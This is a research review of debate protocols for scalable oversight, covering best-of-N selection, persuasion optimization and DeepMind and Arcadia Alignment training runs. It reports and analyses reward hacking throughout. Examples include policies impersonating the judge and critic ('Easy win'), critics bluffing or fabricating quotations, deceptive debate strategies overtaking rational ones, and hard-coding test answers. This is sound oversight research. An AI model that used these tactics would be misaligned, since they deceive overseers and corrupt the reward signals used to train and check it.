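A later experiment found the same upward trend on QuALITY without changing any model's weights. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) started with 35 written debating strategies in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, the strategies competed in a tournament, the better half of each style survived, and a language model wrote new variants of the survivors. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the strategies that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (r = 0.892). That run used only ten questions, and the correlation includes a style that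 the researchers bred to lose, which probably strengthens it.

Reedi and colleagues also selected strategies for helping the judge find the true answer, which requires an answer key. Strategies selected only for winning did at least as well on new questions, though the training sets had between 3 and 100 questions, small enough for any method to overfit. In another run, rational strategies led for most of the generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The ratings don't show whether the judge became less accurate at that point, but the reversal is a reason to be careful about assuming that a rising trend would continue with more selection.

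### The missing answer

Debate must have been ahead of single consultancy before self-play training at NYU, since its average judge accuracy was nine points higher and training added only four. Its lead was larger afterwards. But this compares only two protocols as training methods. Ensembled and double consultancy are different ways of showing the judge speeches from the same consultant model, which Arnesen and colleagues trained to win at single consultancy. Nobody trained consultants on the verdict of a judge who read both cases, as in double consultancy, although that protocol came within two points of debate. A two-turn training run of that kind would show whether debaters gain anything from reading each other's speeches during training.

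In both experiments, the experimenter assigned each debater its answer, so neither group trained a model to answer questions. Every preference pair in the NYU experiment consisted of two speeches defending the same answer. In the odds formula, only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt change the policy. A verdict could therefore make some ways of defending an assigned answer more common, but it couldn't make the model more likely to choose the right answer. The assigned answer was wrong half the time, and if the judge wrongly preferred the case for a false answer, the model learned to argue for falsehoods a little better. In a protocol where the policy picks its own answer, the same mistake would push it towards giving the false one. Kenton and colleagues (2026) have the policy write its own answer, and they list assigned sides and the focus on judge accuracy among the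 main differences between the earlier work and theirs.

Arnesen and colleagues came close to measuring training value when they sorted the questions by difficulty. Before self-play, the debater chose the right answer to defend 66% of the time. Having the final debater choose in the same way would have shown whether learning to win debates made it better at picking the right answer.

Michael, who worked on the NYU experiment, said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the experiments had shown the supervisor could become more accurate, but that the aim was to train more accurate models. He expected this training to need investment on the scale that developers had put into RLHF, with many people giving feedback.

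The judge also had an easier job than it would have in practice. GPT-4-Turbo was far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debater, and its only disadvantage was not seeing the story. Training was therefore less likely to produce a debater that exploited the judge's reasoning errors than if the debater had been the stronger model. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might find arguments that confuse the judge. QuALITY also guarantees that one of the two answers is right, whereas a model that writes its own answers may produce two wrong ones. How the judge should choose between them so that training still moves the model in the right direction is, according to Michael, an underexplored problem.

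## Best-of-N selection as a cheap stand-in for training

Measuring a protocol's training value takes several training runs, so researchers would like a test that uses only samples from existing models to predict which protocol would train the best policy. Such a test would let them discard weak protocols early, and outsiders could apply it to the strongest commercial models, whose weights they can't train.

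### What a test without training can reveal

The simplest test is to compute statistics on transcripts from the starting policy, such as judging accuracy or the correlation between the proposer's reward and the correctness of its answers. These statistics describe the reward only at the start of training, so they can help predict which way the first updates will push the policy but are of little use for predicting later ones.

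Evidence from outside debate suggests that a statistic measured before training can be a poor guide to what happens during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems whose tests had a loophole, and recorded the training step at which at least half of the policy's programs exploited it. Some policies that cheated more before training took much longer to reach that point. Changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate also greatly changed how long the same starting policy took. In one setting, the policy could pass by hard-coding the answers to the visible example tests. Before training, blatant hard-coding was much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass those examples, but hard-coding took over during training.

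Instead of training a policy, an experimenter can sample many outputs from it and give more weight to those the judge scores highly. The common form is best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs. This imitates how training changes the mix of outputs, and the experimenter can choose how much optimization pressure to apply. It can show drift toward outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses, but it can only select outputs the starting policy already produces reasonably often, whereas training can produce new behavior.

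Prompt optimization also leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes the model's instructions. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) have a language model reflect on earlier attempts and rewrite the prompt, whereas reinforcement learning uses only scores. Reedi and colleagues ran a test of this kind with tournaments between written debating strategies. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* points out an advantage of the method, which is that any trick the optimizer learns has to appear in the prompt. MATS, a research fellowship, reports that prompts optimized on exploitable rewards described the reward-hacking strategies in readable language.

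*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt change in a production system that raised the share of explanations a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt did this by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, and the system got no better at identifying defects. This shows that the judge has a weakness, but it is poor evidence about whether or how soon reinforcement learning would find the same weakness, because prompt changes and reinforcement learning search in different ways.

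### Reweighting a pool of answers

Best-of-N selection is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose an experimenter generates a pool of N answers to one question and ranks them by the judge's score, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. If someone draws n answers from the pool, with replacement, and keeps the best one, the probability of ending up with the answer of rank r is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

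The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below r. The experimenter can therefore generate the pool once and calculate the result for any n.

Suppose a judge scores five solutions 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and only the second and third are correct. With n = 2, best-of-n selects the top-scored solution with probability 1 − (4/5)² = 0.36, and the others with probabilities 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04.

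| Draws (n) | Judge's average score for the selected solution | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |

A little selection helps because it makes the two worst solutions less likely to be picked. Heavy selection nearly always picks the solution that the judge scores highest, which is wrong.

The same calculation works for protocols X and Y from the earlier example. Under X, 2% of the answers are wrong but score highest, so the selected answer is correct with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.48ⁿ. This probability peaks at 88% when n is 5, then falls to 82% at 10 and 13% at 100. Under Y, the probability is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 97% at 5 and 99.9% at 10. Best-of-N ranks Y above X from n = 2 onward, even though X has the higher judging accuracy.

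Best-of-N selection reveals the problem so early because it uses only the order of the scores, so the appealing answer's lead of 0.05 counts as much as a lead of 0.5 would. In the KL-penalized formula, where the size of the lead matters, Y overtook X only at a pressure of about 4.8. But best-of-N selection can miss rare mistakes that heavy training could still amplify. If the policy gave the appealing answer once in a million tries, a pool of 50 would contain it in only about one of every 20,000 questions.

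Best-of-N also exposes a judge that is accurate overall but can't rank several answers to the same question. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four the same score. The selection is then random, with an average quality of 0.74.

### A tree of debates

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection to test debate protocols. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had already selected drafts by how persuasive they seemed, but they used multiple-choice questions and measured the judge's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment let the proposer write its own solution and measured how often the selected solution was right, which more closely reflects training value.

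In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question. The same model, instructed never to concede, then wrote 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest protocol, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each debate and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. Its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no". A graded score matters because many solutions would tie at five out of five if the judge gave only verdicts and was sampled five times.

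The calculation works backward from the end of the debate. For each solution, the critic draws m critiques and keeps the one that gives the proposer the lowest score, which uses the selection formula with the ranks reversed. The solution's value is its average score against that critic. The proposer then draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. As n and m grow, this approaches a minimum nested inside a maximum, where the proposer picks the solution that scores highest against the strongest critique. The experimenter can vary n and m separately.

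Suppose each of the five solutions from the last example has two critiques. With m = 2, the more damaging critique gets a weight of 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4.

| Solution | Judge alone | After critique A | After critique B | Value, prompted critic (m = 1) | Value, optimized critic (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2, right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
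| 3, right | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 4, wrong | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5, wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Critique B exposes the mistake in solution 1, which drops from first place to third. With n = 10, the chance of selecting a correct solution rises from 11% to 99%. Optimizing the critic lowers the value of solution 1 further, from 0.50 to 0.30, but doesn't change the order or the accuracy. A stronger critic improves accuracy only if it moves a wrong solution below a correct one.

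### What happened on the three task sets

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions. Some came from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and others from ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles like those Elasky and colleagues used. The rest came from miniF2F-Lean, where the model has to write a mathematical proof that the Lean proof checker accepts. The group chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right between 5% and 60% of the time, so that selection could improve on its usual accuracy.

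Selecting solutions on the judge's score alone gave mixed results. Going from one draw to 20 raised the proposer's accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1, but on LiveCodeBench it raised the win rate and lowered accuracy, as in the five-solution example. Adding a prompted critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and Lean. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate, which suggests that the proposer was persuading the judge to accept invalid proofs.

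Debate adds text as well as opposition, so the group tested whether the extra text explained the gains. They removed the debate and gave the proposer extra room to think, up to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Accuracy rose on all three task sets. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on Lean the extra thinking raised accuracy more than debate did.

The broad pattern held for two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, for two other judges, and on a second set of 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right. On LiveCodeBench, the group also let the judge reason before answering and averaged eight verdicts, which improved selecting on the judge alone but otherwise changed little.

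### Does a stronger critic help?

In these experiments, selecting the best of ten critiques instead of using an ordinary one made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three task sets, although the theory of debate depends on an opponent that is trying to win. Optimizing the rebuttal didn't help either. On LiveCodeBench, the stronger critic seemed to help slightly once the proposer could reply, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

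This is weak evidence against critic training, because the method has trouble detecting small effects. With a pool of 50 critiques, the harshest one carries 18% of the weight at 10 draws and would carry 33% at 20, so the estimates depend on fewer samples as selection pressure rises. The prompted critic also left little room for improvement on some tasks. An optimized critic may have an advantage only once the proposer has learned to beat the prompted one, and 10 or 20 draws may not be enough to reach that point.

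There is another explanation in a follow-up analysis in the comments on the post. Extra critiques can help by averaging out noise in the judge's score or by supplying a stronger attack. Averaging had a large effect, and picking the strongest attack had almost none, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. This complicates the comparison with training, because the unoptimized critic in this method already gets the benefit of 50 critiques per solution, while a training run might generate one. The experiments with imperfect checkers found that random noise in the reward mostly slows learning, so a real run might recover much of the benefit but would need more steps.

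Arcadia Alignment found five LiveCodeBench problems where a stronger critic helped, an effect that the averages don't show. It attributes this to critics computing a counterexample. In one problem, a random walk starts at the center of a tree with N arms of length M, and the task is to find the expected number of steps until the walk has visited every vertex. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which matches the sample in the problem but is wrong.

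In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length one, calculated 6 steps, and noted that the formula also gives 6. The critic insisted the formula was wrong anyway, and the judge still gave the proposer 0.59. In the strongest critique, the critic calculated 4 steps for the same case and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's score for the proposer fell to zero.

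The correct value is 5. The walk reaches one end in one step, returns in one step, and then needs three more on average to reach the other end. Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong, and selection picked the one whose error supported the right verdict. The main judge had to answer in one word, so it couldn't work through the sum. A critic trained against that judge could win just as easily by miscalculating on a correct solution.

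On another programming problem, no critic in the pool found a working counterexample, and optimizing the critic made accuracy worse. The debaters ran without hidden reasoning to save money, which probably made such failures more common. A critic without hidden reasoning tends to claim several flaws and withdraw them one by one, so the judge has stopped trusting it by the time it reaches a real flaw.

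### How far selection resembles reinforcement learning

The best evidence on this comes from work on reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, once by best-of-N and once by reinforcement learning, and measured the true score R. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the scores fitted two different curves:

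$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach the same score, so KL divergence is a bad way to match the two methods. But their curves looked similar when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning gained less true score at first and then peaked higher. Arcadia Alignment relies on this similarity. It expects the slope of accuracy against win rate, more than the accuracy reached, to carry over to training, and grants that the match is less clear with two players.

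Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under best-of-N selection, whether the error came from the proxy's size or the amount of training data. That supports using judging accuracy as a guide to training value, at least among judges of one kind. The result may not extend to different oversight protocols, which can produce very different kinds of error.

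Selection also applies much less pressure. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.4 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for ten draws and about 2 for 20. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on this mathematics, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true score began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take about 60,000 draws. Moderate selection can still be as effective as a training run. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, although the 64 attempts also let it visit many more websites.

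*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites results showing that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL divergence constraint. Like the odds formula, though, this equivalence treats each question separately. Arcadia Alignment gives this as a reason for caution, since training might favor a single phrase or tactic that works on the judge for every question, and selection within each question gives such a tactic no special advantage.

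The group argues that a positive result under selection is necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training. "Not sufficient" seems right, but "necessary" is more doubtful, because a critic that can't find counterexamples when prompted might learn to find them in training. Selection can't show whether this would happen, because it doesn't improve the participants' abilities. The sample is also small, with 28 questions in the main set and ten from LiveCodeBench, and the group didn't test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

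The longest version, a debate with rebuttals, is not especially cheap either. It takes about 52,500 model calls per question, which cost roughly $500 with Sonnet 4.6 and would come to $14,000 for 28 questions. Without rebuttals, it takes 2,550 calls, about a twentieth as many, and each further round multiplies the number of calls again.

Arcadia Alignment said it would compare its results with full training runs, but as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have published that comparison. Experiments by Deng and colleagues suggest that one or two training runs per protocol would give too unreliable a ranking to check best-of-N against. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times and used five of the runs to predict how soon the other five would start cheating. The recipe rankings from the two sets of five had a correlation of only 0.67. A simulator they had fitted to ten runs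 of a much smaller model did better, at 0.85.

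## Reinforcement learning with a debate reward at Google DeepMind

Arcadia Alignment has yet to compare its best-of-N results with full training runs, but Google DeepMind published debate training runs in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on competition mathematics against a weaker judge, with and without a critic. They graded the judge's verdicts and the policy's answers throughout training, so the same runs show how accurate the judge was and how much the policy learned.

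### The training set-up

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had already been through supervised finetuning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, which stayed frozen. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing to imitate a developer that uses its previous model to train the next one. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and half were held out for validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

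The protocols are named for the order of their turns. Protocol A is the simplest form of RLAIF and consists only of a solution from the proposer (Alice in the paper). AB adds a critic (Bob), and ABA adds the proposer's reply to the critic. An RLVR run served as the upper reference, and the other runs used the answer key only for measurement.

The judge's eight votes set the proposer's and critic's rewards, which always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting ½ from each reward would make it zero-sum, as in the original theory of debate, without changing either player's incentives. In ABA, the rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.

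One model plays both roles with different prompts, so training in either role changes the same weights. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random, plays the debate once up to that point, and then samples several versions of the chosen turn. If it picks the critique, for example, the model might write one solution and four critiques of it, and the judge might give the proposer 6, 8, 3 and 7 of its eight votes. Each critique earns the remaining fraction of the votes, so the rewards are 0.25, 0, 0.625 and 0.125, and the update favours the third critique. In AB, roughly half of each batch trains solutions and the other half trains critiques.

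Each player could reason privately, but the judge and the opponent saw only its final text. Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a player that went over the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. The judge's instructions were to decide only whether the final answer was right, to ignore persuasive language, and to reject solutions that relied on advanced results without proving them.

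### Training without a critic

Under protocol A, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The policy's accuracy on validation problems peaked early and then declined.

The policy had learned to write text that looked like part of the judging process, impersonating the judge or Bob. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

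In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile, in order and at various times of day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch the secretary mentions having typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy's answer was 2⁷, or 128, on the reasoning that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might be left and letter 9 would then go on top. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch too, and otherwise the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

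After giving its answer, the policy kept writing as the judge and as Bob, who wasn't part of this run. It wrote "Bob can't find flaws" and later "Easy win". The judge repeated the 2⁷ argument and accepted the answer.

Tricks like this carry over easily to new problems. With RLVR, the reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems. With a judge, this gap was much smaller, and the difference between the two methods was clearer when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data. They concluded that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge has much the same blind spots on every question. Best-of-N selection would not show this effect because it treats each question separately.

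### Training with a critic

In AB, the proposer's reward rose less and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and stayed there. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't impersonate anyone.

Some critiques worked as they are supposed to in the theory of debate. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two sums, E and F, built from three positive numbers, given that E + F = 8. The proposer proved that E can't be lower than about 3.62, assumed that it could equal that value, and got a product of about 15.86. The critic pointed out, well within its 100-word limit, that no three positive numbers give that value of E. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the solution. The proposer's answer was plausible and close to the true minimum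 of about 15.97.

Other critiques were bluffs. In one, the critic claimed that the proposer of a correct solution to a logarithm problem had contradicted itself over a special case, but the judge checked each step and sided with the proposer. Early in training the critic often conceded when it found nothing wrong, but by the end it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues had tried two prompts for the critic, one telling it to confirm correct solutions and one telling it to make the strongest case against every solution. Both led to the same nitpicking, because the critic got more reward for attacking, whichever prompt it was given.

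In their post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They concede that the trained critic fell short of this role. It raised real objections, but it also wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution for what it called catastrophic flaws.

### How large the gain is

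| Protocol | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no critic) | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| AB (debate) | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The baseline scored 72.63 and RLVR scored 77.30, a gap of 4.67 points. Debate scored 74.74, 2.11 points above the baseline, so it recovered 45% of the performance gap.

This measure starts from the baseline's peak, which was already well above the untrained policy. If the policy began at about 66%, plain RLAIF produced roughly 60% of the improvement that perfect labels would have, and debate roughly 77%. The weak judge was therefore a useful source of reward even without debate, as long as training stopped at the right time.

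Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation finds the best short stretch of validation steps in each run, pools the answers from those stretches, and treats every answer as an independent trial, although answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. Based on the published intervals, debate leads by about three standard errors. If the correlated answers carry only a quarter as much information as the calculation assumes, the lead is 1.5 standard errors and the probability is about 93%.

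The pooling also mixes different kinds of run. The three baseline runs use different random seeds, while the debate runs cover the three word limits and one alternative prompt. The upper reference is uncertain too, because it comes from a single RLVR run. If RLVR's true accuracy were at the lower end of the interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap, and if it were equally far above the estimate, 34%. Kenton and colleagues call the gain modest and consider it less important than the fact that accuracy held up afterwards.

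The evidence for debate's stability also has a weakness. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained solutions. They mention this to explain why debate took longer to reach its peak, but it also means the proposer had faced less optimization pressure than the baseline at any given step. Impersonation had taken over the baseline by 30% of the way through the run. At a quarter of the speed, that would have happened after the run ended. None of the three baseline runs used the lower learning rate. Slow training is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy still collapsed in preliminary debate runs where the critic had no word limit, presumably at a similar learning rate. Running a baseline at the debate learning rate until it either hacked the judge or clearly didn't would show how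 much of the stability comes from the critic.

Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the two players had stopped improving by pitting each against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The critic stopped making clear progress about a quarter of the way through the run and the proposer at about 40%, and there was no sign that their strategies were cycling. This is some evidence that training had settled, as the equilibrium arguments for debate require. But the opponents were only 5% of the run apart, so the check could have missed a slower cycle.

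### Which property of the judge mattered

To test whether weak judges gain more from debate, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could then solve almost none of the problems by itself. The judge's MCC held up best under ABA, next best under AB and worst under A, and the policy's accuracy followed the same order. With the standard judge, ABA showed no advantage over AB in preliminary runs, because AB already kept the judge's performance stable.

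For a single judge, the protocol that kept the judge accurate for longest also trained the best policy. This relationship did not hold across judges. The weakened judge under ABA had a lower MCC than the standard judge under AB, but their MCCs fell at about the same rate, and the policies they trained reached nearly the same accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge degrades may matter more than its initial accuracy, although lower initial accuracy does slow learning.

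This agrees with the GRPO model of Rad and colleagues, in which a judge whose accuracy stays mediocre only slows learning. A judge that starts out accurate but keeps getting worse may eventually reward wrong answers more than right ones.

The policy's improvement alone can lower the MCC, but only slightly here. If a judge's acceptance rates stay fixed at 90% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones, its MCC is 0.53 when the policy is right 65% of the time and 0.52 when it is right 75% of the time. A steady decline therefore means the judge was getting worse at telling right from wrong in the solutions the policy had learned to write.

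The usual judging experiment measures the starting level, which is the wrong quantity if the rate of decline is what counts. Measuring the rate takes a training run and an answer key, and anyone who has both can grade the policy directly. An early stretch of training might be enough to estimate the rate without a full run, but Kenton and colleagues didn't try this. Their suggestion also rests on comparing a handful of curves for one kind of task. ABA trains solutions with only a third of each batch, so some of its extra stability could again come from slower training.

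In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues separated the judge's accuracy from the policy's more directly by prompting the players to deceive. They told the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict in either direction. In one early solution, the proposer did a calculation that found nothing but still answered 1024, and the judge rejected the solution. Sometimes the proposer revealed its instructions, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

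Accuracy started much lower in these runs, but training overcame the effect of the prompts, and each protocol reached a peak accuracy similar to its usual one. With the weakened judge and both players prompted to deceive, the critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them. The judge was less accurate than in ordinary debate, yet the policy's peak accuracy was about the same. A critic that bluffs against every solution lowers the reward for right and wrong answers alike, so right answers may still earn a higher reward. Arcadia Alignment similarly notes that the proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's doesn't, provided the signal is informative on average.

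Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of making the judge's job easier without a critic, and both backfired. In the first, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, in the hope that a correct solution would expose the mistakes in a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that graded single solutions. The judge's preferences depended on more than correctness, and pairwise comparison trained the policy towards those preferences more efficiently. That makes sense, because when both solutions are correct, the judge must still choose between them on some other basis.

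Most judging experiments before 2026 asked the judge to choose between two answers, so this result is a reason to be careful about applying their rankings to training. But it came from a preliminary run without separate validation problems. Kenton and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy at pairwise comparison before training, so they haven't shown that the ranking of the two formats reversed.

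The second idea was for the proposer to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

### Whether rebuttals help

Studies of debate from 2026 found conflicting results on the value of letting the proposer answer its critic. The table groups the results by what the judge's score was used for.

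| Use of the judge's score | Effect of adding a rebuttal | Effect of optimizing the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no optimization | No change in verdicts | Not tested |
| Best-of-N selection | Better on code and puzzles, worse on Lean proofs | No measurable gain over a prompted critic |
| Reinforcement learning, standard judge | No gain in preliminary runs | Frozen critics no better than no critic, in preliminary runs |
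| Reinforcement learning, weakened judge | Better | Not tested |

The first row comes from Elasky and colleagues, the second from Arcadia Alignment, and the other two from Kenton and colleagues. The studies used different tasks and models, so some of the disagreement may not be due to rebuttals.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the critics behaved. A rebuttal is useful when the critic has said something false that the judge might believe. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics could agree with the proposer, and most of their errors came from endorsing wrong solutions rather than inventing objections. A proposer has no reason to correct a critic that wrongly agrees with it. Arcadia Alignment told its critics never to concede, and in reinforcement learning the critics stopped conceding on their own, so in both cases the proposer often had a false objection to answer.

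The judge's ability matters too. In the logarithm problem, the standard judge recognized the critic's bluff without help. The weakened judge was easily swayed in AB, where the critic routinely fabricated quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In one ABA debate with this judge, the proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations. The critic named no error but urged the judge to look closely at part of the calculus. The proposer replied in a few sentences that its derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

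The policy's first answers improved, but the exchanges were poor. Proposers used their rebuttals to accuse the critic in bold and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues still found that the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics in ABA than in AB, which they treat as tentative evidence for extra turns.

Rebuttals can help even when the judge isn't weak, since the programming result from Arcadia Alignment held up when the judge could reason before voting. Adding a rebuttal to an AB debate makes it ABA, so the proposer rather than the critic speaks last and can make a claim that nobody answers. Having the last word can also help the wrong side, as it seems to have done on the Lean proofs.

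### Whether the critic has to learn

Theoretical arguments for debate assume an opponent that improves along with the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, a prompted critic helped, but an optimized one added no measurable benefit. Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic must be trained together with the proposer.

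Differences in optimization pressure could explain both results. A frozen judge and a frozen critic together form a fixed reward function, and a policy trained against it for long enough can learn solutions that the critic handles badly. In their post, Kenton and colleagues conjecture that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Best-of-N selection applies much less pressure, so a prompted critic may work well in selection but fail in training. Best-of-N would then be a poor test of whether a protocol needs a trained critic, even if it ranks protocols correctly in other respects.

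The evidence that a frozen critic fails is thin. Kenton and colleagues mention it without figures, in a single sentence about preliminary experiments that also covers runs that allowed draws. The frozen critics also differed from the trained one in other ways. The researchers called them through an API, so they may have been worse at the task than the policy. A trained critic also shares its weights with the proposer, and practice at finding errors in mathematics might make the policy better at avoiding them. Separating these effects would require comparing a trained critic with a frozen copy of the same model, and a shared model with two separate ones. Separate models would double the memory needed.

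To find out how good a critic could become, Kenton and colleagues froze the solutions and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its initial verdict.

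Elasky and colleagues proposed two conditions, that the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and that the judge makes good use of the critic. In these runs, the first looks achievable and the second looks like the bottleneck. If so, a better critic would add little to training value unless the judge also became better at using its arguments.

### Checkable answers and word limits

Kenton and colleagues could measure hacking precisely in mathematics, but mathematics is an easier test than the tasks that need a judge. They expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in disputes about writing quality or research strategy, where the judge has no derivation to check. For such tasks, they propose using smaller models as the policy and the judge, and a stronger model, which takes no part in training, in place of the answer key. The measurement of training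 value would then be only as accurate as the stronger model's judgments.

Because only the final answer was graded, finding a mistake in a solution didn't settle the verdict. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the advantage that debate should have over unaided judging. In the problem where the proposer claimed 1024, the judge tested that number over several pages, at first miscalculated one of the roots, and wrongly recalled that 1024 was the published answer.

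The result also depends on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack. Longer critiques gave the critic more ways to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

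A short limit may not leave the critic room to explain a subtle error, and a judge that misses such errors will reward answers that contain them. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They chose their limits by trial and error on problems with known answers. A developer working on a task without known answers would have to guess whether a limit that worked for mathematics would also keep the critic honest enough on that task.

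## Debate training runs in which the judge or the protocol failed

Kenton and colleagues needed tight word limits to stop their critic from winning almost every debate. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller, similar experiment without such limits, also training a policy on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Their critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers, but the policy's answers still improved.

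### Better answers and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used set of competition questions. They compared four sources of reward. In consultancy, the judge reads only the proposer's solution, as in DeepMind's protocol A. In the short debate, a critic replies to the solution before the judge decides. In the long debate, the proposer then answers the critic and the critic speaks again. The fourth source is RLVR. They expected RLVR to perform best and consultancy worst.

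Another design considered was a debate in which each debater writes a solution and the two argue over which is better. Without assigned sides, the debaters often wrote essentially the same solution, then agreed with each other or argued about trivia.

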